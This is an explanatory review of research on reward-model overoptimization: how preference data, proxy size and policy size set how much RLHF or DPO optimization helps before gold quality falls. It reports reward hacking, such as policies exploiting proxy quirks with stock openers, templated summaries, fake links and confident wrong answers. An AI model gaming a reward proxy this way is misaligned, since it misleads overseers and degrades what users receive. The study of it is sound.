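However, the argument depends on the rewards being independent. In the model, learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models are useful largely because they can score answers that nobody has compared, and they start with knowledge from pretraining. The probability p partly makes up for this. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes from one prompt to another.

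### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow in line with log(pM). With a smaller budget, a developer misses gains the data could support, and with a larger one, risks overoptimization.

The table gives the formula's values for p = 1. The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, in which the researchers construct a dataset and a policy that come close to the limit. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K suitable answers from the ranked set and returns the best one. Increasing the budget K stops helping once the group includes the whole ranked set, at about K = log √(2M).

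| Comparisons | Upper limit on useful budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Budget the construction can use (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8σ | 3.5 |
| 6,000 | 9.4 | 4.3σ | 4.7 |
| 60,000 | 11.7 | 4.8σ | 5.8 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ | 6.7 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, and the upper limit on the gain by about 37%. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats to the budget limit. For best-of-n, the number of samples worth drawing therefore grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, from roughly 3,300 to 1.6 million in this example.

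The last two budget columns differ by a factor of two. When both budgets are large, the gains differ only by a factor of √2, and in that sense the theorem is tight. But a developer optimizing against a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons would still not know whether to stop at 6.7 nats or 13.3.

The upper limit is also uncertain because p is unknown for real datasets. If p is 0.001, the limit falls to 6.4 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 0.8 nats for 600. The same increase in data then multiplies the limit by about 2.8 instead of 1.4. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works, because once pM is large, ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats whatever the value of p.

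### Testing the formula

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of Qwen3 proxy (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them off, and used the gold model to choose the better answer in each pair. They then trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 of the resulting comparisons.

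For the evaluation, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy. They then fitted these peak heights with the formula a + b × f(M), trying four functions for f. Each fit used ten dataset sizes, with a and b as free parameters.

They repeated the analysis with noisy labels, which differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of pairs. They also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers so that an answer's probability grows exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. The table gives R², the share of variation in peak height that each formula accounts for, in four of the ten settings.

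| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment is strong evidence that additional comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence that the peak height follows √(log M) in particular. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M fits almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fits significantly better, though by small margins.

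The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over such a short range the square root is close to a straight line. They would differ more with larger datasets. Increasing the dataset from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would increase peak height further, by 59% of the rise seen in the experiment under √(log M) and by 74% under log M.

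The high R² values are also weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem, because the fits test only the general shape of the growth and not the predicted values. In the theorem, p appears inside the logarithm and σ sets the scale, but the fitted formula leaves out p and has two free coefficients.

It also doesn't test the rule for setting the budget. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not its location. Their best-of-n experiments stopped at 8,192 samples, or 8.0 nats, well short of the 13.3 nats the formula allows for the largest dataset when p is 1. If a proxy's gold reward was still rising at that point, its recorded "peak" was the last value they measured.

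The number of prompts and the number of training steps also grew with the amount of data. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The wider range of prompts might account for much of the improvement. (This is separate from the number of prompts used to train the policy, although using only a fifth of those sped up reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).) Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest allowed 500. The extra passes in the 2022 experiments had no effect on gold reward, but they only quadrupled the number of steps.

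The model assumes Gaussian rewards, but Aouad and colleagues examined the gold rewards for four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed toward low values. The formula still fit well, which suggests that it doesn't depend on exactly Gaussian rewards. Nobody has yet tried it with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers name both as future work.

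### Why gold reward would level off with an ideal proxy

In the theorem, the gain stops growing when the data runs out, but it doesn't fall. This is because the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof scores each answer by its posterior mean, which is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. An answer that has won many comparisons scores above μ. An answer that nobody has compared scores exactly μ, so optimizing against the proxy doesn't favor it.

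With this proxy, every policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward, so the proxy-gold gap is zero at every budget. A larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the highest achievable proxy score and the gold reward that goes with it can't fall as the budget grows. Gold reward rises until it reaches the limit set by the data and then stays flat, so there is no onset of overoptimization.

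A decline requires a proxy that departs from the posterior mean, for example by giving confident scores to answers unlike any in its training data. Suppose that half of all answers resemble the training data and the proxy scores them perfectly. It scores the other half at random, with a spread twice as wide as that of the true rewards. A policy then keeps only the answers with the highest proxy scores.

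| Share of answers kept | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward with the overconfident proxy | Gold reward with the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 23% | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 9% | 2.4 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
| 3% | 3.4 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

Rewards are in standard deviations above the average. Both proxies score familiar answers the same way, but the posterior mean scores every unfamiliar answer zero. The overconfident proxy gives some unfamiliar answers high scores at random, so stronger selection fills the top of the ranking with them and gold reward falls back toward zero. The posterior mean avoids this without more comparisons.

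In this example, gold reward doesn't fall below its starting value, because unfamiliar answers are as good as any others on average. It would fall below zero if unfamiliar answers were worse than typical ones, as is often the case with text. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model with this property. In its illustration, a humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

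Marklund and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information the proxy contains about the designer's preferences. This can't exceed the size of the preference dataset. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer produces a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information, while an optimizer with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. Both models therefore imply that preference data limits how much optimization is useful. Beyond that limit, Aouad and colleagues predict no further gain, while Marklund and colleagues predict catastrophe.

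Developers can't simply switch to the ideal proxy, because calculating a posterior mean requires a prior, which specifies how likely different rewards were before anyone saw the data. Abram Demski's essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that maximizing such an average is safe only if the prior is correct, or if the estimates are at least calibrated, meaning not systematically too high or too low. Calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection in extreme cases that have rarely come up before, and strong optimization tends to find those cases. Demski accepts that averaging over many possible reward functions may allow more optimization before things go wrong, but sees this as a difference of degree. A reply to the essay suggests making the set of possible reward functions large enough that it surely contains the right one, but Demski doubts that this is practical.

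### Comparisons that cover the policy's new answers

If unfamiliar answers cause the decline, developers could collect comparisons that include them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried a version of this with a model that acts as a clinical counselor. Their original proxy was trained on about 30,000 preference examples based on psychologists' annotations. When they optimized the policy against it, the policy's score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the proxy score kept rising. The policy had picked up habits that the proxy overrated, such as beginning replies with "Okay", which it did in about 60% of them by the end.

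Another language model had compiled a list of such habits during training. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing a high-scoring reply with none of the listed habits and a reply to the same prompt with at least one. They added these pairs to the original data, retrained the proxy and optimized the policy again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the habits that emerged were new.

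Adding 50% more preference pairs didn't prevent the decline, but these pairs contained no new human judgments. Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred replies partly by their scores from the original proxy, so its other mistakes could carry over to the retrained one. Retraining also barely changed the proxy's accuracy on the test set (from 78.48% to 78.61%), which is consistent with the idea that proxies with similar test performance are similarly robust.

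Another approach is to repeat the cycle of reward modeling and policy training, with comparisons of the policy's latest answers in each round. Gao and colleagues estimated what this would achieve if α and β stayed the same in every round and the distances d covered in each round simply added up. If k rounds together cover a distance d, the gold reward under reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

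Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak comes k times as far out in d, or k² times as far in nats, and is k times as high. Two rounds would quadruple the onset in nats and double the peak height. The researchers did not test the formula, but they expected it to fail for large k, because each round would then cover too short a distance for the scaling law to hold.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained an agent over repeated rounds to play a text game about household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The proxy is a process reward model, which scores each action instead of only the final result. It learns from rollouts (recorded attempts at the game) and whether they succeeded, without preference labels. In each round, the agent's success rate rose and then leveled off, which Choudhury attributes to overoptimization. Retraining the proxy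 on 10,000 rollouts from the latest agent allowed further progress. Success on new games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. The third round added only 2.3 percentage points, while the formula for repeated rounds predicts equal gains from each.

This study also looked at whether the amount of data in a single round matters. With a proxy trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while its proxy score continued to rise. Choudhury suggested that too few rollouts could be a cause and trained other proxies on 70,000. But Choudhury used these larger datasets to compare two training losses, which performed about equally well, and doesn't report whether the decline came later or disappeared.

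The closest evidence comes from another experiment in the study, which combined a proxy trained on 10,000 rollouts with estimates from 70,000 rollouts of a separate, moderately skilled agent. Without those estimates, the success rate was unstable and at one point fell from 64% to 32%. With them, it rose steadily to 82% over 700 steps. The additional rollouts may have helped, but they came from a different agent and changed the reward itself, so the improvement can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

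## Policy size: fixed reward models and policies that act as their own reward model

A larger or better-trained proxy allows more optimization before gold reward falls. In the 2022 experiments, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policy sizes, so the little direct evidence they provide doesn't support the idea that larger policies overoptimize sooner because they are better at finding answers the proxy overrates. In direct alignment, where one network is both the policy and the reward model, small models overoptimize sooner than large ones, but the experiments can't show which of the network's two roles is responsible.

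### Two policies against one proxy

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results.

The larger policy had a higher gold reward before optimization, but its gold reward rose less before peaking. This difference was clearest under best-of-n. The two policies' gold rewards peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the proxy-gold gap was nearly the same size. Since the larger policy gained less gold reward, its proxy score must have risen less too.

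Gao and colleagues had two reasons to expect the larger policy to peak much earlier. It had less to gain, and in their experiments on proxy size, proxies that produced smaller gains also produced earlier peaks. They also thought a larger policy might learn more from each step of reinforcement learning, much as larger proxies improved faster with the same data. But the larger policy moved a shorter KL distance per step.

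Speed of learning can't matter under best-of-n, where KL divergence depends only on n, the number of samples per prompt. With this method, gold reward peaked at about the same n for both policies.

The 2022 formulas suggest that a policy that gains half as much gold reward but peaks at the same KL also loses half as much beyond the peak. In both formulas, the onset depends only on the ratio of α to β, and for a given onset the peak height is proportional to β, so such a policy has half the α and half the β. A larger proxy, by contrast, lowers β under reinforcement learning but leaves α unchanged. The gentler decline is an inference, because Gao and colleagues don't report separate coefficients for the two policies.

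Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues call this part of their work brief and say that a more careful study might find trends they missed. The larger policy was the same size as the gold model, so the experiment provides no evidence about policies more capable than the model that defines quality.

### The Bayesian explanation

To explain the result, Gao and colleagues used an idea published a few months earlier. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, examined what reinforcement learning would produce if it worked perfectly. Without a penalty on KL divergence, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. With a penalty, the best policy gives each answer the probability

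π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r/c) / Z.

Here π_ref is the starting policy, r is the proxy score and c is the KL coefficient, which sets the strength of the penalty. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Aouad and colleagues used this exponential tilting in their experiments. It has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the proxy score as the evidence that updates it.

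Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, the proxy scores the good answer 1 point higher, and c is 0.5. The update then multiplies the odds of the good answer by e², or about 7.4, for any policy. The table compares its effect on two imaginary policies, the larger of which starts out better.

| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good answer before | 50% | 80% |
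| Chance of the good answer after | 88% | 97% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The larger policy gains less and moves less far from its starting point, as in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations used to fine-tune it, and so would start from a better prior without optimizing the proxy any harder.

The Bayesian argument explains the smaller gain more easily than the equal onset. If a policy moves entirely to a set of answers that made up a fraction p of its original output, its KL divergence from the original policy is log(1/p), or about 7 nats for answers that came up once in a thousand samples. For two policies to peak at the same KL, the answers that the proxy badly overrates should therefore be about equally rare in both policies' original output, which the argument doesn't guarantee.

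Also, Korbak and colleagues analyzed training with a KL penalty, but the policy-size runs had none. Gao and colleagues treat the two cases as equivalent because the penalty had acted like early stopping, but it did so only for gold reward, not for proxy scores. Korbak and colleagues add that their account doesn't yet explain why reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, the pattern that makes d a convenient variable.

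### Smaller gains for policies of up to 200 billion parameters

A later study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), covers a much wider range of policy sizes but measures less about each policy. It trained policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against fixed reward models and measured how much each improved on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

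Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, although only the improvement shrinks with policy size, not the policy's quality. They suspect inaccurate reward models are the cause. The gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the cause can't simply be that the largest policies were too large for their reward model. A policy that starts with more correct answers also has fewer mistakes to fix. And if large policies move less far in KL per step, as they did in the 2022 experiments, the same training schedule would stop them earlier on the curve.

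Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gain less from a fixed reward model and that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL. The study's results match the first finding but don't show whether the second holds, because it doesn't plot quality against KL for each size. The closest evidence is a long run with more than 200,000 prompts, in which the reward rose steadily while performance on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then leveled off.

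Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model while training a 9-billion-parameter policy. With PPO and four sampled answers per prompt, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7% to 52.3% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, which they used to test general chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results. They suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data. If so, the benefits of a larger reward model may depend on how consistent the labels are.

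### When a fixed proxy isn't equally accurate

The same proxy reward model can work better for one policy than for another. The 2025 paper *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compares reward models' accuracy on answers from a standard dataset with their accuracy on the policy's own answers. Reward models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the policy's answers tended to cause reward hacking. The paper also reports that reward rose faster when the reward model's scores varied more across the starting policy's answers. Accuracy on the policy's answers and variation in their scores both depend on the policy as well as the reward model.

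A change in policy size can therefore alter the proxy's accuracy even though the proxy's weights stay the same. This matters to anyone asking whether larger policies are better at exploiting errors, though it may not matter to a developer who wants to know what will happen when a larger policy replaces a smaller one. To separate the change in accuracy from any difference in exploitation, researchers would need to measure how often the proxy and the gold model agree on each policy's answers before optimization begins.

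Most later studies with scalar reward models have not varied policy size alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses policies of 1 billion to 3 billion parameters but pairs each with a proxy of the same size. It also uses a different gold model for the larger pairs, so policy size, proxy size and the gold model all change together.

Experiments with language-model judges that varied only the policy size have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the largest policy trained against a reasoning judge peaked highest but earliest. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria that the judge wrongly credited increased at a similar rate for three policy sizes.

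### One network with two roles

Direct alignment has no separate proxy to hold fixed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the best-known method, DPO, by rearranging the formula for the ideal policy. If a policy is the best possible response to some reward, that reward must be

r = c log(π/π_ref) + c log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out. For a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss becomes

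−log(1/(1 + e^−z)), with z = c[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with c log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. The network therefore has an implicit reward for every answer, which depends on how much more or less probable the answer has become since training began. Researchers can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without sampling new answers or running reinforcement learning.

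If c is 0.1 and training multiplies the probability of A by e⁵ and divides the probability of B by e⁵, then z is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be the same if the probability of A fell by a factor of e⁵ and that of B fell by a factor of e¹⁵. Both answers would then be less likely, and the lost probability would have gone to other answers, which may not appear in the preference data.

The KL coefficient c controls how far the policy tends to move. With c at 0.01, the two log ratios would have to differ by 100 instead of 10 to produce the same loss, so a smaller coefficient gives the policy a larger KL budget.

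In DPO, a larger network means both a larger policy and a larger implicit reward model. The 2022 experiments suggest that the larger reward model should delay the peak and that the larger policy should hardly move it. If so, larger DPO models should overoptimize later, but observing this wouldn't prove that the larger implicit reward model caused the delay.

### Three sizes of Pythia

The main evidence comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used three open Pythia models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on about 92,000 preference pairs. They tested three losses, all of which use the quantity z, with seven KL coefficients each.

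| Loss | Formula | Value at z = 0 | Value at z = 1 | Value at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log(1/(1 + e^−z)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO always rewards a larger margin between the two answers, but by less as the margin grows. SLiC stops rewarding a larger margin at z = 1, and IPO penalizes any margin beyond that point.

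The researchers used a win rate instead of a gold reward. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 new prompts. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. With the same KL coefficients, it moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. IPO also generally kept KL divergence lower, which is consistent with its penalty on large margins.

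Much of the decline happened early in training. In runs with large KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached its highest win rate after about a quarter of an epoch, and the smaller models also tended to get worse after that point. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, only about 30 steps after the learning rate reached its full value. The timing is approximate because the researchers evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run.

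An onset measured in epochs doesn't transfer well between experiments. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped for every base model tested.

Larger models don't necessarily avoid the decline. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters with similar losses and plotted win probability against the likelihood each policy gave to preferred answers. A curve fitted the results better than a straight line, reducing the error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, so the relationship was about equally curved at both sizes. However, likelihood isn't KL divergence, and these figures don't show where either model peaked.

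### Why training on fixed pairs can still go wrong

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers that the proxy reward model can score wrongly. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so Rafailov and colleagues explain its decline differently. They point out that the preference pairs cover a tiny part of all possible text and leave the policy's behavior on other text almost unconstrained.

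In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer and splits the remainder evenly between the first two.

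The researchers also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. With all three losses, the network often moved substantial probability to paths that weren't in the training data. These examples show that the losses permit such a shift, but not that it becomes less common as networks grow.

Performance on the training task was also a poor predictor of policy quality. With DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had little or no correlation with the win rate. With IPO the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both. At any one size, a more accurate implicit reward didn't mean a better policy. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the 2022 hypothesis in which equal validation loss means equal robustness, at least when the same network is both policy and reward model.

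### The fit of the 2022 formula

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

A quadratic in d has the same form as the 2022 formula for best-of-n, apart from a constant term. The data therefore support using d rather than KL as the variable, but they can't distinguish between the two 2022 formulas. The formulas' predictions differ most at values of d well beyond the peak. Neither formula can hold as d keeps growing, because both eventually predict a negative win rate, which is impossible.

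*RePO* (2025) gives another reason not to infer much from a good fit. The paper applies the same formula to models of 8 billion and 9 billion parameters trained with a different direct alignment loss. It replaces d with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, and the formula still fits the win rates accurately. A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many curves that rise and then fall, whatever causes the fall.

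### Do small models rely more on answer length?

Rafailov and colleagues investigated why smaller models overoptimized sooner. One candidate explanation was answer length, a much simpler feature than quality. They had each policy answer new prompts and measured how much of the variation in its implicit reward could be predicted from length alone.

Length predicted the implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and better when the KL budget was small. The researchers propose that a model with limited capacity, whether because it has few parameters or because a small KL budget keeps it close to the reference model, relies more on simple features, which then cause errors on unfamiliar answers.

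Reliance on length was greatest at small KL budgets, but overoptimization was worst at large ones. Length might help explain why a small model does worse than a large one at the same KL, but it can't easily explain why either gets worse as KL increases.

Part of the relationship may also be arithmetic. An answer's log probability ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. In a policy's own answers, each term is zero or positive on average, so the total tends to grow with length even if the policy has no preference for long answers.

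In a more direct test, the researchers added a length correction to the training loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This improved length-adjusted win rates, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse. Shi and colleagues also found no obvious relationship between the average length of a model's answers and the likelihood it gave to preferred ones. Length is at most one of several features that small models overuse.

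### Different sizes need different training settings

Another weakness of the Pythia comparison is that all three models used the same learning rate. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using the same nine combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient at every size, plus some additional combinations at each size. They ranked the combinations by the quality of the models' chat responses, as judged by another language model.

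The rankings for the two smallest models were similar, and so were those for the three largest. Between the two groups, every correlation was negative (−0.13 to −0.72), so settings that worked well for small models tended to work badly for large ones. The best learning rate was highest at 1.7 billion parameters and generally fell as models got larger.

These differences are large compared with the benefit of DPO. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO improved the chat rating by 176 Elo points, but the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart. The worst settings left the model with a lower rating than it had before DPO. A researcher who trained models of two sizes with the same settings could easily mistake the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate for an effect of model size.

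It isn't clear which way this would bias the Pythia results. If smaller Pythia models also do best with higher learning rates, the shared rate was relatively low for the 1-billion-parameter model, which makes its early decline more surprising. But the best settings in the Qwen3 experiments also depended on the preference dataset, and each combination had only one training run.

Mahadik and colleagues compared settings but didn't measure the KL at which quality peaks, so the onset for each size at its own best settings isn't yet known. Even that measurement wouldn't separate the effect of policy size from the effect of reward model size, because the same network plays both roles. To separate them, researchers could take the implicit reward from one DPO-trained network, keep it fixed, and optimize policies of several other sizes against it.

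## Human raters and hand-written rewards: earlier evidence on size

Most of the evidence on reward model size comes from experiments that treat the score of a larger "gold" model as true quality. Three earlier studies, published between September 2020 and April 2022, used other measures: human ratings, a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, and formulas written by the researchers. None had people rate policies at many KL distances for several sizes of reward model, but they show that overoptimization also occurs without a gold model.

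### Human ratings of overoptimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against a single reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, for example, produced policies with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The most heavily optimized policy reached 250 nats.

The paper plots the rise and fall in human preference but doesn't give the peak in nats. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the same work, gives it in terms of predicted reward instead. The best summaries scored at about the 99th percentile of the human-written ones, and further optimization made them worse. The reward model's training data probably contained few summaries that deserved higher scores, so it had little to learn from beyond that point.

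The policy at 250 nats wrote summaries that followed a template. When a Reddit user asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent also described someone "stubbornly" doing something despite a "reasonable compromise offer", and ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

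Later work has confirmed the rise and fall many times, both with gold models and in Rafailov and colleagues' study of DPO-style training on the same Reddit summarization task. But the human-rated curve covers only one reward model, so we can't tell from it whether a larger one would have moved the peak. Comparing the final policies doesn't answer this question either, because each policy had a reward model of its own size. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, compared with 61% for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

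Human raters compared different proxies under best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples (6.6 nats). One proxy was ROUGE, a standard formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. The others were three learned reward models. Human-rated quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the learned models. This improvement came from replacing a crude formula with a learned model, not from making a learned model larger.

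### What accuracy shows about size

Stiennon and colleagues also trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, the largest model would be about 11 points more accurate than the smallest, and using the largest dataset instead of the smallest would add about 3 points.

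Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that data mattered more. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. For comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

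where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5. When they trained on the summarization comparisons instead, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The average of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore hide a jump, and neither study gives a general rate for trading size against data.

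An average can also hide errors that get worse with size. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better. The table shows how often each model gave that summary the higher score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
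| Original | The same summary with an irrelevant "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Post title | Post title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Version that a person improved by shortening it | Version before the edit | 63.6% | 66.0% |

The larger reward model was much better at rejecting the irrelevant question but much worse at rejecting a repeated title. It was hardly better at favoring the shortened summary, which people preferred 76.2% of the time. A policy could therefore still gain reward by padding its summaries, whichever model it was optimizing against.

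The reward models were also less accurate on summaries from an optimized policy. Given two summaries from a policy that had only imitated human-written ones, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time and the smaller one 67.5%. When the summaries came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, these figures fell to 62.3% and 57.4%. Labelers also agreed with one another less often on these summaries (60.4%, down from 70.8%), so part of the drop is probably because the pairs were harder to judge. The larger model lost less accuracy, but the difference is within the margin of error.

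Stiennon and colleagues' accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about the onset of overoptimization. Later experiments on direct alignment and on reward models as teachers, covered in the previous section, weaken that evidence further, because high static accuracy often did not lead to a better policy.

### A second reward model as the check

To avoid collecting new human ratings for every policy, Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized policies against one model, the "train" model, and scored the results with both that model and the other, the "test" model. If the train model has picked up a chance mistake from its half of the data, a policy that exploits the mistake should gain more on the train score than on the test score.

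The train and test scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train score was higher. The start of this gap is a different kind of onset from the peak in gold reward, because the test score may still be rising when the gap opens.

Bai and colleagues ran the experiment with seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two ways:

- They trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. They describe the results for different policy sizes as similar, without giving a separate point of divergence for each.
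- They trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Policy and reward model grew together, so these runs can't separate their effects.

Comparing a policy of a given size across the two sets of runs isolates the effect of reward model size. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, which fits the later gold-model finding that smaller proxies bring an earlier and lower peak. This evidence is rougher, however, because the researchers stopped some unstable runs early, especially with small models, and limited replies to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. Almost all the comparisons used to train the reward models also involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies' replies were often unlike the training data.

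Bai and colleagues also argue that larger reward models are more robust because, after 200,000 samples, larger test models gave scores that rose more steeply with policy size. This result suggests that larger reward models are better at telling good policies from bad ones, but it doesn't measure how long a policy can train against them before it starts exploiting their mistakes.

### Mistakes that both halves share

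If both halves of the data contain the same mistake, it won't make the two scores diverge. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Reward models trained on either half could learn to reward fake links. A policy that invented more of them would then raise both scores, and the experiment would show no overoptimization.

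One of Bai and colleagues' test questions was about how US presidential elections work. The better reply was an admission of not knowing the answer, and the worse one was a confident explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the worse reply much higher. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make the split-data experiments inconclusive.

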